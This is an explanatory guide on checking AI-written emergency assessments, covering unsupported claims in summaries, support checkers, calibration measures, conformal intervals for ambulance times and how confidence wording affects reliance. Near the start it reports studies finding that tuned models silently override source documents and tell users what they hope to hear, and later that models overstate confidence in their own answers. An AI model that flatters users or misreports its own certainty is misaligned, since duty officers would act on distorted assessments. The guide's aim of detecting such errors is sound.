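Training may add to the problem. After a model's initial training, developers adjust it so that people find its answers helpful and acceptable, a stage often called alignment training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of summaries, attributes some departures from the source to this stage, which it argues leads models to override a document silently. A model that has learned to satisfy its user may also lean towards what the user hopes to find. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that a popular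 chatbot's default responses gave people false confidence and kept them within their existing biases. The Alabama graphic fits that pattern, since the chatbot supplied a risk when the manager asked for help in stressing one.

An instruction such as "report only what the document states" costs nothing and belongs in any summarising tool, but it cannot replace a check.

### How often it happens

Published error rates for document summaries age quickly. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review, cites a rate of about 3 percent for GPT-4, a 2023 model. More recently, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic checkers to test 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. MiniCheck, a program built for this task, found no support for 28.8 percent of the claims, while a language model acting as judge found none for 11.0 percent. Of the 2,000 claims,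 8.7 percent failed both checks and 31.1 percent failed at least one. The study concludes that these measurements cannot identify the true rate of unsupported claims.

Even the lowest of these figures matters for a summary with many claims. If 8.7 percent of claims lacked support and the errors were independent, about six in ten summaries with 10 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. An agency might see fewer errors because Reddit comments are messier than a gauge log, but the comments resemble the social-media posts that reach an emergency operations centre.

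Newer models still have this problem in related tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the software packages they named did not exist, depending on the model. The lowest rate was about the same as that of the best model in 2024. Some of the five were small, inexpensive models, and inventing a package name is a different error from misreading a field report.

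None of these studies measures how often a leading model of late 2026 adds unsupported claims when it summarizes documents it has been given. To measure this for its own tool, an agency needs someone to compare the claims in a sample of past summaries with the logs and calls that were summarized.

### Splitting the text into claims

A mostly accurate summary can still contain one false sentence that puts people in danger, so each claim has to be checked separately. Each claim should be small enough for one piece of evidence to confirm or refute it, and complete enough to make sense by itself. "It is rising there", for example, needs the river, the place and the time added. Claims must also keep the speaker's qualifiers, so if a caller said "I think the bridge is out", the claim should not be shortened to "the bridge is out".

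Words that join claims need the same care. "Water is on Mill Road because the levee has breached" contains three claims: that water is on the road, that the levee has breached, and that the breach caused the water. The third could be false even if the other two were true. If a tool splits the sentence at "because" and drops the word, it loses the causal claim, which is the most likely of the three to mislead.

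A recommendation can depend on claims that are not in the text. For example, a recommendation to evacuate Zone 4 relies on the water reaching Zone 4, which is not stated in the Mill Road message. Chang and Chang's proposed format for recording a model's reasoning has fields for unstated premises and missing evidence. Even a simple tool can include the question "What else would have to be true for this recommendation to make sense?"

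### Observation, inference, forecast or recommendation

Chang and Chang argue that a system should identify a claim's type before testing it, because different types need different evidence. Their scheme is much more elaborate than an operations centre needs, since four types cover most emergency assessments.

An observation states what a person saw or heard, or what an instrument measured, and the record of it is its support. An inference states something that nobody in the sources perceived, so it needs evidence that favours it over other explanations. Water on a road is not enough to infer a breach, because a burst main, heavy rain or a blocked drain could also explain it. A forecast needs a method, current inputs and a record of past performance; assigning it a probability is a separate task. A recommendation needs support from the facts and forecasts it depends on, and from the plan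 or rule that connects them to the action.

Whether a statement is an observation or an inference depends on how the source arrived at it, not on its wording. "The levee has breached" would be an observation from an engineer standing beside the gap and an inference from a caller who saw only a wet road. A satellite image is a record of something observed, but a detector's flag on that image is an inference made by a program.

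Once the type is clear, the system or a person compares the claim with its source. If the source states the claim and nothing contradicts it, the operator should see it unchanged. If the source supports only a weaker claim, the assessment should make that claim instead, such as "a caller thinks the bridge is out" rather than "the bridge is out". If nothing supports the claim, the system should leave it out of the assessment but keep it in the log. If a source contradicts the claim, the operator should see both versions with their times, because two field reports made an hour apart may both have been correct when written.

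Grist's article gives a small example of a model rightly leaving out details it had not been given. A New Mexico county had sent a flood alert that told people to evacuate without naming the place or who should go. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher, had a model from the company EM1 rewrite it. The new version left bracketed gaps for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates. Filling those gaps with plausible names would have made the alert smoother but more dangerous. The rewrite also named the sender, which the original had not, so a careful reviewer would still check where that name came from.

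Checking an assessment against its sources can reveal unsupported claims, but not important facts that were left out. The Mill Road message, for example, never mentions water on the road, which is the best-supported fact available. A person or a second program also has to go through the call, the image and the posts and check whether the assessment includes each important observation.

### How automatic support checkers work

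Night-shift staff cannot compare every sentence with its source by hand, so developers have built *support checkers*, programs that assess whether a source document supports a claim. Some return a yes or no, and others return a score to which the agency applies a cut-off. *Thomson* (2026) describes two test sets that pair a news article with a machine-written summary or summary sentence, where the task is to decide whether the article directly supports it. The checker has to assess whether the claim follows from the source's meaning, because counting shared words is not enough, particularly when the summary heavily rephrases the article.

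A checker can fail by passing an unsupported claim or by rejecting a supported one. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports both rates for its own checking engine and for single models working alone. These are its results on three of the eleven test sets:

| Test set | Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (model-written text based on supplied documents) | Engine | 84.9% | 90.8% |
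| | Model A alone | 92.7% | 78.9% |
| TofuEval-MeetB (summaries of meetings) | Engine | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| | Model A alone | 97.3% | 64.7% |
| ExpertQA (answers to specialist questions) | Engine | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| | Model A alone | 70.1% | 51.3% |

The engine usually catches more unsupported claims than the single models, but it also rejects more supported ones. Meeting summaries are probably the closest of these to a condensed radio log, and the engine missed more than a quarter of the unsupported claims in them.

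Even with percentages like these, a checker can wrongly reject many claims when most claims are supported. RAGTruth contains 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. The engine would correctly reject about 1,150 of the unsupported claims but also about 2,280 of the supported ones, so two out of three rejections would be wrong. An agency that automatically deleted every rejected claim would lose about twice as many supported claims as unsupported ones. Among the claims the engine passed, fewer than 1 in 100 would be unsupported, compared with nearly 8 in 100 before the check. Model A would wrongly reject only about 1,100 claims but would pass twice as many unsupported ones. For a busy operator, a pass from a good checker is therefore informative, while a rejection is mostly a reason to look at the claim again.

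Automated fact-checkers can fail to recognize conflicting evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared systems that sort claims into supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence. On AVeriTeC, one of the test sets, a system built on a large Llama model scored 0.82 out of 1 for refuted claims but 0.00 for conflicting evidence, where random guessing scored 0.14. The paper suggests that the conflicting evidence category may be poorly defined. It also attributes most failures to faulty labels in the test data, so a difference of a few points between two checkers may not show that one is better. Emergency reports often conflict, and these results suggest that a person should resolve the conflicts.

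### When the checker shares the mistake

Asking a model to check its own summary offers little protection against unsupported conclusions. Chang and Chang explain that a model's answer, its review of that answer and its repeated attempts all draw on closely related patterns, so their agreement may reflect those patterns and be weak evidence that the answer is true. Using a different model as the checker helps more, but it was probably trained on much of the same text. If both models were trained on many stories in which water near a levee means a breach, the second may infer a breach from inadequate evidence just as the first did.

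Separate error rates for a writing model and its checker therefore don't show how many unsupported claims will get through. Suppose the writing model produces 10 unsupported claims in every 100, and the checker, tested separately, misses one in five such claims. Two would get through. But if the checker tends to accept the same mistakes the writing model makes, and misses half of them, five would get through. The agency therefore needs to test the two together. Two checkers can also disagree widely with each other. For Reddit Answers, they agreed barely more often than chance on whether evidence the tool had retrieved but not displayed supported a claim.

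A support checker tests whether a claim agrees with a document, so it can fail in a subtler way when that document is wrong. In the ship case, a checker that compared the formatted report with the analyst's findings might well have passed every sentence, because the findings already included the false conclusion. Only a comparison with the original intelligence on the manifest could have exposed it. The same failure would occur at Mill Road if the detector had labelled its flag "breach" and the checker treated that label as evidence.

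A program can check some claims without a language model by looking up a town in a list of place names, a population in a county table, or a river level in the gauge's record. These lookups do not depend on a language model's assumptions, though the tables can be out of date. A place-name lookup would have removed "Orangeotild" before the map went out. Lookups cannot check inferences such as one about a sting jet, so a person with the relevant expertise should see consequential inferences before they go out.

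### Abstaining without losing a weak warning

Withholding every weakly supported claim would keep the Mill Road breach off the screen, but it would also hide the first sign of a real breach. The earliest evidence of a disaster is often a single call, so a filter that requires several independent sources is most likely to withhold a warning early on, when operators have the most time to act.

Missing a single piece of information can have terrible consequences. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation of a missile strike that hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The investigators found that one of the two central failures was a missed note from an intelligence analyst. A system that ranks information by how many sources repeat it would put such a note near the bottom.

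Weak warnings also do harm. As a rainstorm approached after the 2017 Thomas Fire in California, Santa Barbara County told people in its voluntary evacuation zone to stay alert and be ready to leave. Grist reports that most of them should have left immediately. The mudslide that followed killed 23 people. Some residents stayed because they did not want to evacuate for the second time in a month, which is a reason not to issue a warning at every doubtful sign. The case shows that too weak a warning and too many warnings can contribute to the same deaths, but because people wrote these alerts for the public, it does not measure how an AI system's abstention would affect a duty officer.

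The fact-checking study found that language models overuse "not enough information" on informal material, where the evidence is often related to the claim but doesn't settle it. Automatic checkers are likely to do the same with social-media posts about a flood.

When the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, the system should withhold the conclusion but still report the observation. Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue in which a planning model predicts success, but its other scores indicate that the situation is unfamiliar and the prediction poorly supported. The system defers the plan, asks for a drone observation, revises the claim and approves a different route. They have not tested this sequence, but it makes sense for any decision that allows time for another observation. Because the system asks for the missing fact when it abstains, the operator knows what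 to do next.

The strength of evidence needed to show a warning on the screen depends on the harm it describes. Suppose one weak report in 50 proves true and each takes five minutes to check. The agency then spends a little over four hours of staff time for every real event it finds. That is worth doing to find a levee breach, but not a blocked side street. For threats to life, the system should therefore show an unconfirmed possibility as a question to resolve. It should also indicate when it has held back a conclusion.

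### Rewriting the Mill Road message

Splitting the 02:10 message into claims, and adding those it omitted or assumed, gives this:

| Claim | Type | What the sources offer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is water on Mill Road | Observation | One emergency call, and one video shared in four posts | Show as reported |
| The levee has breached | Inference | A detector's flag on one satellite image; the caller did not mention the levee | Qualify: possible, unconfirmed |
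| Water will reach Zone 4 | Forecast | Nothing | Withhold, and name the gap |
| Zone 4 has 1,200 residents | Factual record | Nothing in the six items | Withhold until someone looks it up |
| Residents should evacuate | Recommendation | Depends on the breach and on the forecast | Replace with a check and preparation |

The population figure does not fit neatly into any of the four types. It is a stored observation from an earlier count, and checking it in a table is faster than debating which type it is.

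One could simply add "may" to the original: "The levee may have breached and residents may need to evacuate." That sentence is harder to fault and no more useful, because it gives the same vague doubt to every claim and still leaves out the water. "Evidence consistent with a breach" is worse, since it sounds like a finding while excluding almost nothing. Clearer wording names who or what observed something, puts the observation before the inference, and states what nobody knows yet. The message could read:

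> Water is **reported** on Mill Road, based on one emergency call and one video. Its cause is unknown. A possible levee breach is **inferred** from one satellite image flagged by a detector, but it is unconfirmed. The **recommended** actions are to send a crew to the levee now and to prepare an evacuation of Zone 4 but not start it, because no forecast shows water reaching the zone. No person has checked this assessment.

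Mentioning the breach may lead an officer to picture one and interpret the next call accordingly. Leaving it out would be riskier here because a real breach could threaten lives, and the possibility is the reason to send the crew to the levee as well as the road. The new version is more than three times as long as the original, but it takes perhaps 20 seconds to read, which is short enough for an evacuation decision. After the crew's report at 02:31, the officer can drop the inference and the evacuation plan, while the report of water on Mill Road remains correct.

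## Producing a probability worth showing

The rewritten Mill Road message describes a levee breach as possible, and the duty officer will next ask how likely it is. Almost any AI system can produce a probability, but it is worth showing only if the system's earlier probabilities have matched how often the events happened, and if tonight's case resembles those earlier cases. Both conditions are hard to meet for levee breaches because so few occur.

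### Where the number comes from

An image detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it to give high scores to images that people have labelled as breaches and low scores to the rest. An image that scores 0.9 resembles the labelled breaches more closely than one that scores 0.6, but it does not necessarily have a 90% chance of showing a breach. Developers can find out how often images with that score show a breach only by counting past cases.

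Flood forecasters often run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count the outcomes, a method called an *ensemble*. If the river tops its levee in 12 of 50 runs, the raw probability is 24 percent. But all 50 runs share the model's faults. If the model's riverbed is deeper than the real one, every run will underestimate the water level, so forecasters have to check these percentages against past floods.

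There are several ways to get a probability from a language model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods on medical consultations and grouped them by whether they use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, compare repeated answers to the same question, or ask the model directly how confident it is.

As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple method that averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer. The result measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. "The levee has breached" and "the levee has given way" make the same claim, but the model divides probability between the two wordings. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal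 Honesty Alignment* (2025), these probabilities appear well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but differ substantially from actual accuracy in free text, which is what an operator reads. Commercial model providers often do not release these probabilities.

Asking the model for a percentage works with any product and adds only a sentence to the prompt. However, the percentage is itself generated text and shows human habits such as rounding. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that on one test ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5 in 91 percent of their replies. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "true" as the confidence.

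The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers report a breach, the confidence is 85 percent. This measures how stable the model's answer is, but agreement adds little evidence that the claim is true, as when a model checks its own summary.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics, using eight reasonable versions of the prompt and settings. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders' labels. A tool that reported these unanimous answers as 100 percent certain would have matched the coders on 79 percent of them. Some questions fit two topics, so the coders may not always have been right.

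Yorke also tested a score based on word probabilities, sending every output that scored below 0.99 to a human reviewer. This rule flagged 0.9 percent of outputs with one version of the prompt and 41.0 percent with another. The lowest figure came from a prompt that made the model reason before answering, and the procedure may have read the score from the wrong place in the text. An agency that changes its prompt should therefore assume that a given score no longer means what it did before.

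Another approach is to train a separate estimator on past claims that people have marked true or false. Some estimators, called probes, use the language model's internal signals, while others are language models that assess the claim itself. Both kinds need marked claims, which few emergency agencies keep.

### Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

A *reliability diagram* shows whether a system's probabilities can be taken literally. It groups past claims into bands by stated probability, such as 80 to 89 percent, and plots one point for each band. The horizontal axis gives the stated probability, and the vertical axis gives the share of claims that proved true. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence.

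Suppose the Mill Road system assigned a probability of 90 percent to 200 past claims, and 140 of them were true. The observed rate is 70 percent, so the point lies 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the whole diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

> ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |yₖ − pₖ|

Here N is the number of claims, nₖ is the number in band k, pₖ is their average stated probability and yₖ is the share that proved true. With all 200 claims in one band, the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The result depends on how many bands the tester chooses, so two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same bands.

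The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Each of the 140 true claims contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 60 false ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (1.4 + 48.6) / 200 = 0.25. If the agency restates all 200 claims at 70 percent, each true claim contributes 0.09 and each false one 0.49, and the score falls to (12.6 + 29.4) / 200 = 0.21.

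Replacing a band's stated figure with its observed rate is called histogram binning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists two common alternatives. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, which makes an overconfident classifier's probabilities less extreme. All three methods need past outcomes, and the agency should test the correction on claims that were not used to fit it. The 0.21 above is slightly optimistic because it was calculated on the same 200 claims that produced the 70 percent. Even with 200 claims, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 63 and 76 percent.

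The restated figures are calibrated, but they do not help an officer decide which of two claims to check first, because every claim now has the same number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. A better system might put half of the claims at 95 percent, with 95 of 100 true, and the other half at 45 percent, with 45 of 100 true. In total, 140 of 200 claims would still be true and the ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would drop to 0.15. Because ECE does not measure this difference, *CALIBER* (2026) also reports AUROC, a ranking measure. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC given earlier for AIDR, the tweet-sorting platform, applied here to how well confidence separates right answers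 from wrong ones.

These scores can also mislead a buyer who compares two products. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that if a system gives every claim the same confidence q and a share a of its claims is true, its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Suppose two products both give every claim 90 percent confidence. If 70 percent of the first product's claims are true and 85 percent of the second's are, they score 0.25 and 0.13, and the lower score makes the second look far better calibrated. When Yang and colleagues controlled for accuracy in real models, the ranking often reversed. An agency should therefore test rival products on the same set of its own past claims and look at how confident each one is when it is wrong.

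### How well language models estimate their own accuracy

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. In a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found that the models stated an average confidence of 88 percent but were right 79 percent of the time. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and current age and had to guess the age at death, then estimate the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, their average estimate was 34.2 percent, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. For a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average estimate of 80.5 percent and a true probability of 92.0 percent.

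An agency cannot fix this by subtracting nine points from every probability, because that would make the probabilities for easy claims less accurate and leave those for hard claims far too high. Models built to reason at length did better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for chat models. However, the test is unusual because the difficulty is visible in the question, whereas a field report gives a model no such cue that a fact is missing.

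Newer models vary widely in how well they state probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, which matters for an agency that picks a small model for speed or to run on its own computers. The smallest models may give no usable signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were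 right.

Even a leading model can be badly wrong about its own chances. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They removed the problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7 percent, and it solved nine problems, or 10.3 percent. The bands below are a reliability diagram in numbers:

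| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE is 0.513 and the Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50 percent every time. Even so, a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, although that estimate is rough because there were only nine successes. An emergency agency could use such probabilities to decide which claims to check first without displaying the percentages.

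Research mathematics is very different from flood reporting, and the selection of problems probably made the overconfidence worse. When a model selects the tasks on which its confidence is highest, that confidence will be too high for many of them. Alerting tools make a similar selection when they show operators only the claims with the highest confidence. A tool may therefore appear better calibrated in a test on all its claims than it is on the claims operators see.

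*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation attributes it to them rather than to the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60 percent when they were attributed to the model. Developers could use this by presenting a draft claim to the model as someone else's before asking for a probability. This is easy to try, but they would need to check the new probabilities against outcomes, just as with the old ones.

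Separately trained estimators have produced some of the best results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained language models on records of right and wrong answers, and the models reached an ECE below 0.03. However, they learned from trivia and exam questions, which are available in the thousands with known answers. None of these studies tested claims about live emergencies, so they can help an agency choose a method but can't show how often claims rated 90 percent would be correct in its own control room.

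### Why a good average can fail for a rare event

The satellite flag at Mill Road calls for a different calculation. Suppose that 1 percent of levee sections breach on such a night, and that the image detector finds 95 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of intact sections. For 10,000 sections on nights like this one, the counts would be:

| | Breached | Intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
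| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flagged sections, 95 have breached, so a flagged section has a 16 percent chance of having breached. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16. Most flags are false, as with the wildfire detector described earlier.

Two other percentages are available for the same claim, but neither applies. The 90 percent is the language model's own output, and past claims given that figure were true about 70 percent of the time. The 70 percent is an average over every kind of claim the system has made at that level, most of them probably about ordinary things such as water on a road. Suppose that only 10 of the 200 past claims reported a breach and that one of those was true. Breach claims would then have been right 10 percent of the time, and the other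 190 claims 73 percent of the time. Ten cases are also too few for calibration, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 40 percent.

The 16 percent is a better starting point because it concerns levees and uses the detector's actual error rates, but it is only as reliable as the 1 percent breach rate used to calculate it. If one section in 1,000 breaches on such nights, the probability that a flagged section has breached is about 2 percent, and if one in 20 does, it is 50 percent. Halving the detector's false flags would raise the 16 percent to 28 percent, while catching every breach would raise it only to 17 percent. Agencies should therefore ask vendors how often a product flags intact levees at night and in heavy rain, as well as how many breaches it catches. The emergency call would also change the probability, but combining it with the detector's result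 is a separate step.

A 16 percent chance is still 16 times the rate before the flag, and ample reason to send a crew.

The usual scores barely change when a system helps with events this rare. A system that ignored the satellite and gave every section a 1 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.0099. One that used the flags correctly, giving 16 percent to flagged sections and 0.05 percent to the others, would score 0.0085. The second system directs crews to 95 of the 100 breaches, but its score is only 0.0014 better. For rare and dangerous events, an agency should count missed events and false alarms separately and not average them with results for routine claims.

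### Intervals for forecasts, and the ambulance study

When a system predicts a quantity, such as a river's height or an arrival time, the operator needs a range. *Conformal prediction* builds one from the system's past errors. For example, given 99 past forecasts of a river's height that were not used to train the model, the method measures how far each was from the real height and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres and the new forecast is 3.2 metres, the 90 percent interval runs from 2.8 to 3.6 metres.

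Together with the 99 past errors, the new forecast's error makes 100. If it is equally likely to take any place when they are ordered by size, it has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. In general, with n past errors and a target of 90 percent, the rule takes the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. The errors need not follow a bell curve or any other particular shape, but there must be enough of them, because a 99 percent interval based on 99 errors already has to use the largest.

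The assumption that the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order is called exchangeability. An unprecedented disaster violates it. If all 99 past errors come from ordinary storms and a dam upstream fails, the new error will probably be larger than all of them. The system would still print 2.8 to 3.6 metres rather than a wider interval, because nothing in the calculation detects that conditions have changed.

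Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, applied the method to real ambulance journeys in the Skåne region of Sweden. They illustrate its value with a patient who needs an ambulance within 12 minutes. One ambulance should arrive in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and another in 11 minutes, give or take 1. A dispatcher who sees only the 10- and 11-minute estimates would send the first, although the second is safer.

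The researchers used 20,738 trips from 2020 and 2021. Their neural network's predictions were wrong by an average of 4.4 minutes. The simplest conformal method set an interval of 8.8 minutes on either side of the predicted travel time for every trip. These nominal 90 percent intervals contained the real travel time in 89.1 percent of test cases. The result was similar when the researchers repeated the test with 20 random divisions of the data.

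A fixed margin again worked well only on average. It was too wide for short trips and too narrow for long ones. For the longest quarter of trips, the intervals contained the real travel time in only about 83 percent of cases, so about one trip in six fell outside its range, where the dispatcher would expect one in ten. A more flexible method, *conformalized quantile regression*, first estimates a low and a high travel time for each trip and then adjusts both using past errors. Its intervals contained the real time for between 88.9 and 91.6 percent of trips in every distance group, but they were about three minutes wider on average.

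Routes with little history did worst, although this was checked only with a cruder range, a 95 percent margin around the overall average travel time. That range contained 96.5 percent of all trips but only 44.2 percent of those on routes that appeared five times or fewer. An ambulance sent around a flooded road is likely to be on such a route.

The study supports the method for ordinary operations. About 70 percent of the trips were routine and only 11 percent were emergencies. The random divisions mixed data from both years, so the tests did not show whether intervals from one year hold in the next. The researchers also removed trips with an average speed below 5 km/h because such records often include waiting time, but an ambulance stuck behind a washed-out bridge could look the same in the data. Abid and colleagues state that the system cannot account for rare or unprecedented events such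 as major road closures or simultaneous casualty incidents. They have not yet tested whether dispatchers make better decisions with the intervals.

### Scores for social-media reports after earthquakes

A system can also attach two numbers to a claim, neither of which is the probability that the claim is true. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) had a language model rate the plausibility of posts from six earthquakes, on a scale of 1 to 5, and its confidence in each rating, from 0 to 100. With each post, the model received estimates from the US Geological Survey's PAGER system of the shaking at that location and the earthquake's likely deaths and losses. The researchers ran the assessment three times per post and averaged the results.

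The plausibility ratings covered the whole scale, and the confidence figures ran from about 20 to 100, with a large cluster at exactly 100. A rating of 5 with a confidence of 100 means the model gave full confidence that the post fits the official estimates, but an operator who sees "100%" beside the post could easily take it as proof that the building has collapsed. The cluster is also a reason to doubt the figures, because the model has 9 billion parameters, and near-maximum confidence is common in models in that size range.

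Nobody compared the ratings with what happened on the ground. The researchers showed that the ratings varied from post to post, and that summaries written from differently rated posts often differed in content. Random ratings would vary too, so neither result shows that the ratings separate true reports from false ones. The number of posts is also unclear, since the abstract mentions more than 200,000 but the counts for the six earthquakes add up to 28,681.

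Surprising events are a particular problem for this approach. Douglas and colleagues cite the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, which brought down a single high-rise in distant Bangkok while the rest of the city suffered little structural damage. Regional estimates would have made an accurate report of that collapse look implausible. They therefore suggest that analysts examine posts with low plausibility and high confidence, which may be rumours or real local disasters. The ratings can help an analyst sort large numbers of posts, provided that nobody discards a group unread and that the screen labels plausibility as "fit with official estimates" and confidence as "model's certainty about that fit".

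### When to report no reliable probability

For some claims the right output is "no reliable probability". Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, suggest a way to think about this, though they have not tested it in practice. An organisation should decide in advance how strong the evidence must be for a given decision, and require stronger evidence where mistakes have worse consequences. If the evidence falls short, the organisation should gather more, defer the decision or add safeguards. Their measure concerns whether the evidence is good enough to act on, so it is closer to evidence strength than to confidence.

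They illustrate this with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and report the same 94 percent accuracy. One introduced the system through a randomized comparison, logs every case in which a clinician overrides it and watches for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend relying on that figure. Two counties that display "16%" for a levee could differ in the same way.

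A system should withhold the number when nobody has recorded how often claims of that kind prove true, or when the record contains only a handful of cases. It should also withhold it when current conditions fall outside that record, for example because the river is higher than in any past case, the images come from a new satellite or the vendor has replaced the model. Software can check for many of these changes. The model's own figure may not drop when it should, because models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. The system should also withhold the number when it depends almost entirely on an assumption nobody can support. For example, the system can reasonably show the officer "about 16 percent" if the 1 percent breach rate comes from the county's own records of similar nights. If the rate is a guess, the range runs from 2 to 50 percent or wider.

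The software should not replace a missing probability with a default number. Filling in 50 percent would overstate the chance of a breach roughly threefold by the calculation above, and filling in zero would hide the warning. Sorting by probability would push a claim without one to the bottom of the list, so the system should rank such claims by the harm they describe. At Mill Road, the entry could read, "Possible levee breach. There are too few past cases to give a reliable probability. A crew at the levee can confirm or rule it out."

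Using this label for everything would be as unhelpful as false precision. An agency can reduce the number of cases that need it by recording outcomes. The crew's report at 02:31 showed that one flag and one breach claim were false, and logging those results takes a minute. The agency also has to log outcomes for some claims that nobody acted on and some levee sections that the detector did not flag. Otherwise the record will be distorted, and the agency won't learn how many breaches the system misses.

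## Showing probability and evidence strength

A system can show the duty officer a 16 percent chance of a levee breach as a number, as the word "unlikely" or as a coloured icon. A filter that hides everything below 50 percent would keep it off the screen entirely. Researchers have tested some of these displays, mostly on members of the public and almost never under a deadline. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, made participants wait 10 seconds before they could submit an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, made participants look at the screen for at least 30 seconds. Any account of how each format fails a hurried operator therefore relies mostly on reasoning about what the format requires the reader to do.

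### What readers take "confidence" to mean

Warren and colleagues showed eight regular users of AI tools mock-ups of a chatbot with a confidence rating under each answer. All eight wanted such a rating, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but the belief that the answer has already been checked is the most dangerous one in a control room.

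AI developers use "confidence" to mean probability, while intelligence analysts and climate scientists use it to mean something close to evidence strength. "Low confidence" beside the levee claim could therefore mean that a breach is improbable or that the estimate rests on little evidence, and a tired reader may conclude that the matter isn't serious. The experiment that followed the interviews used "low confidence" and "30%" as two versions of the same rating, but a 30 percent chance of a levee breach would be an emergency. It is safer to leave "confidence" off the screen and show "chance" and "evidence" on separate lines.

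### Words and the official scales

Words such as "likely" are quick to read and easy to repeat over a radio, and they avoid false precision. But small differences in wording can change what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 52 percent of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 80 percent after "I'm pretty certain it's", and 84 percent after either "It's most likely" or "I am sure it's".

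Admissions of doubt sharply reduced how often people relied on an answer. After "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", they relied on it only 4 percent of the time, although someone who is 95 percent sure could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure". The word "maybe" may explain much of the drop. Either way, a phrase that leads people to disregard nearly every answer is a poor way to deliver a warning that is probably wrong but still needs a response.

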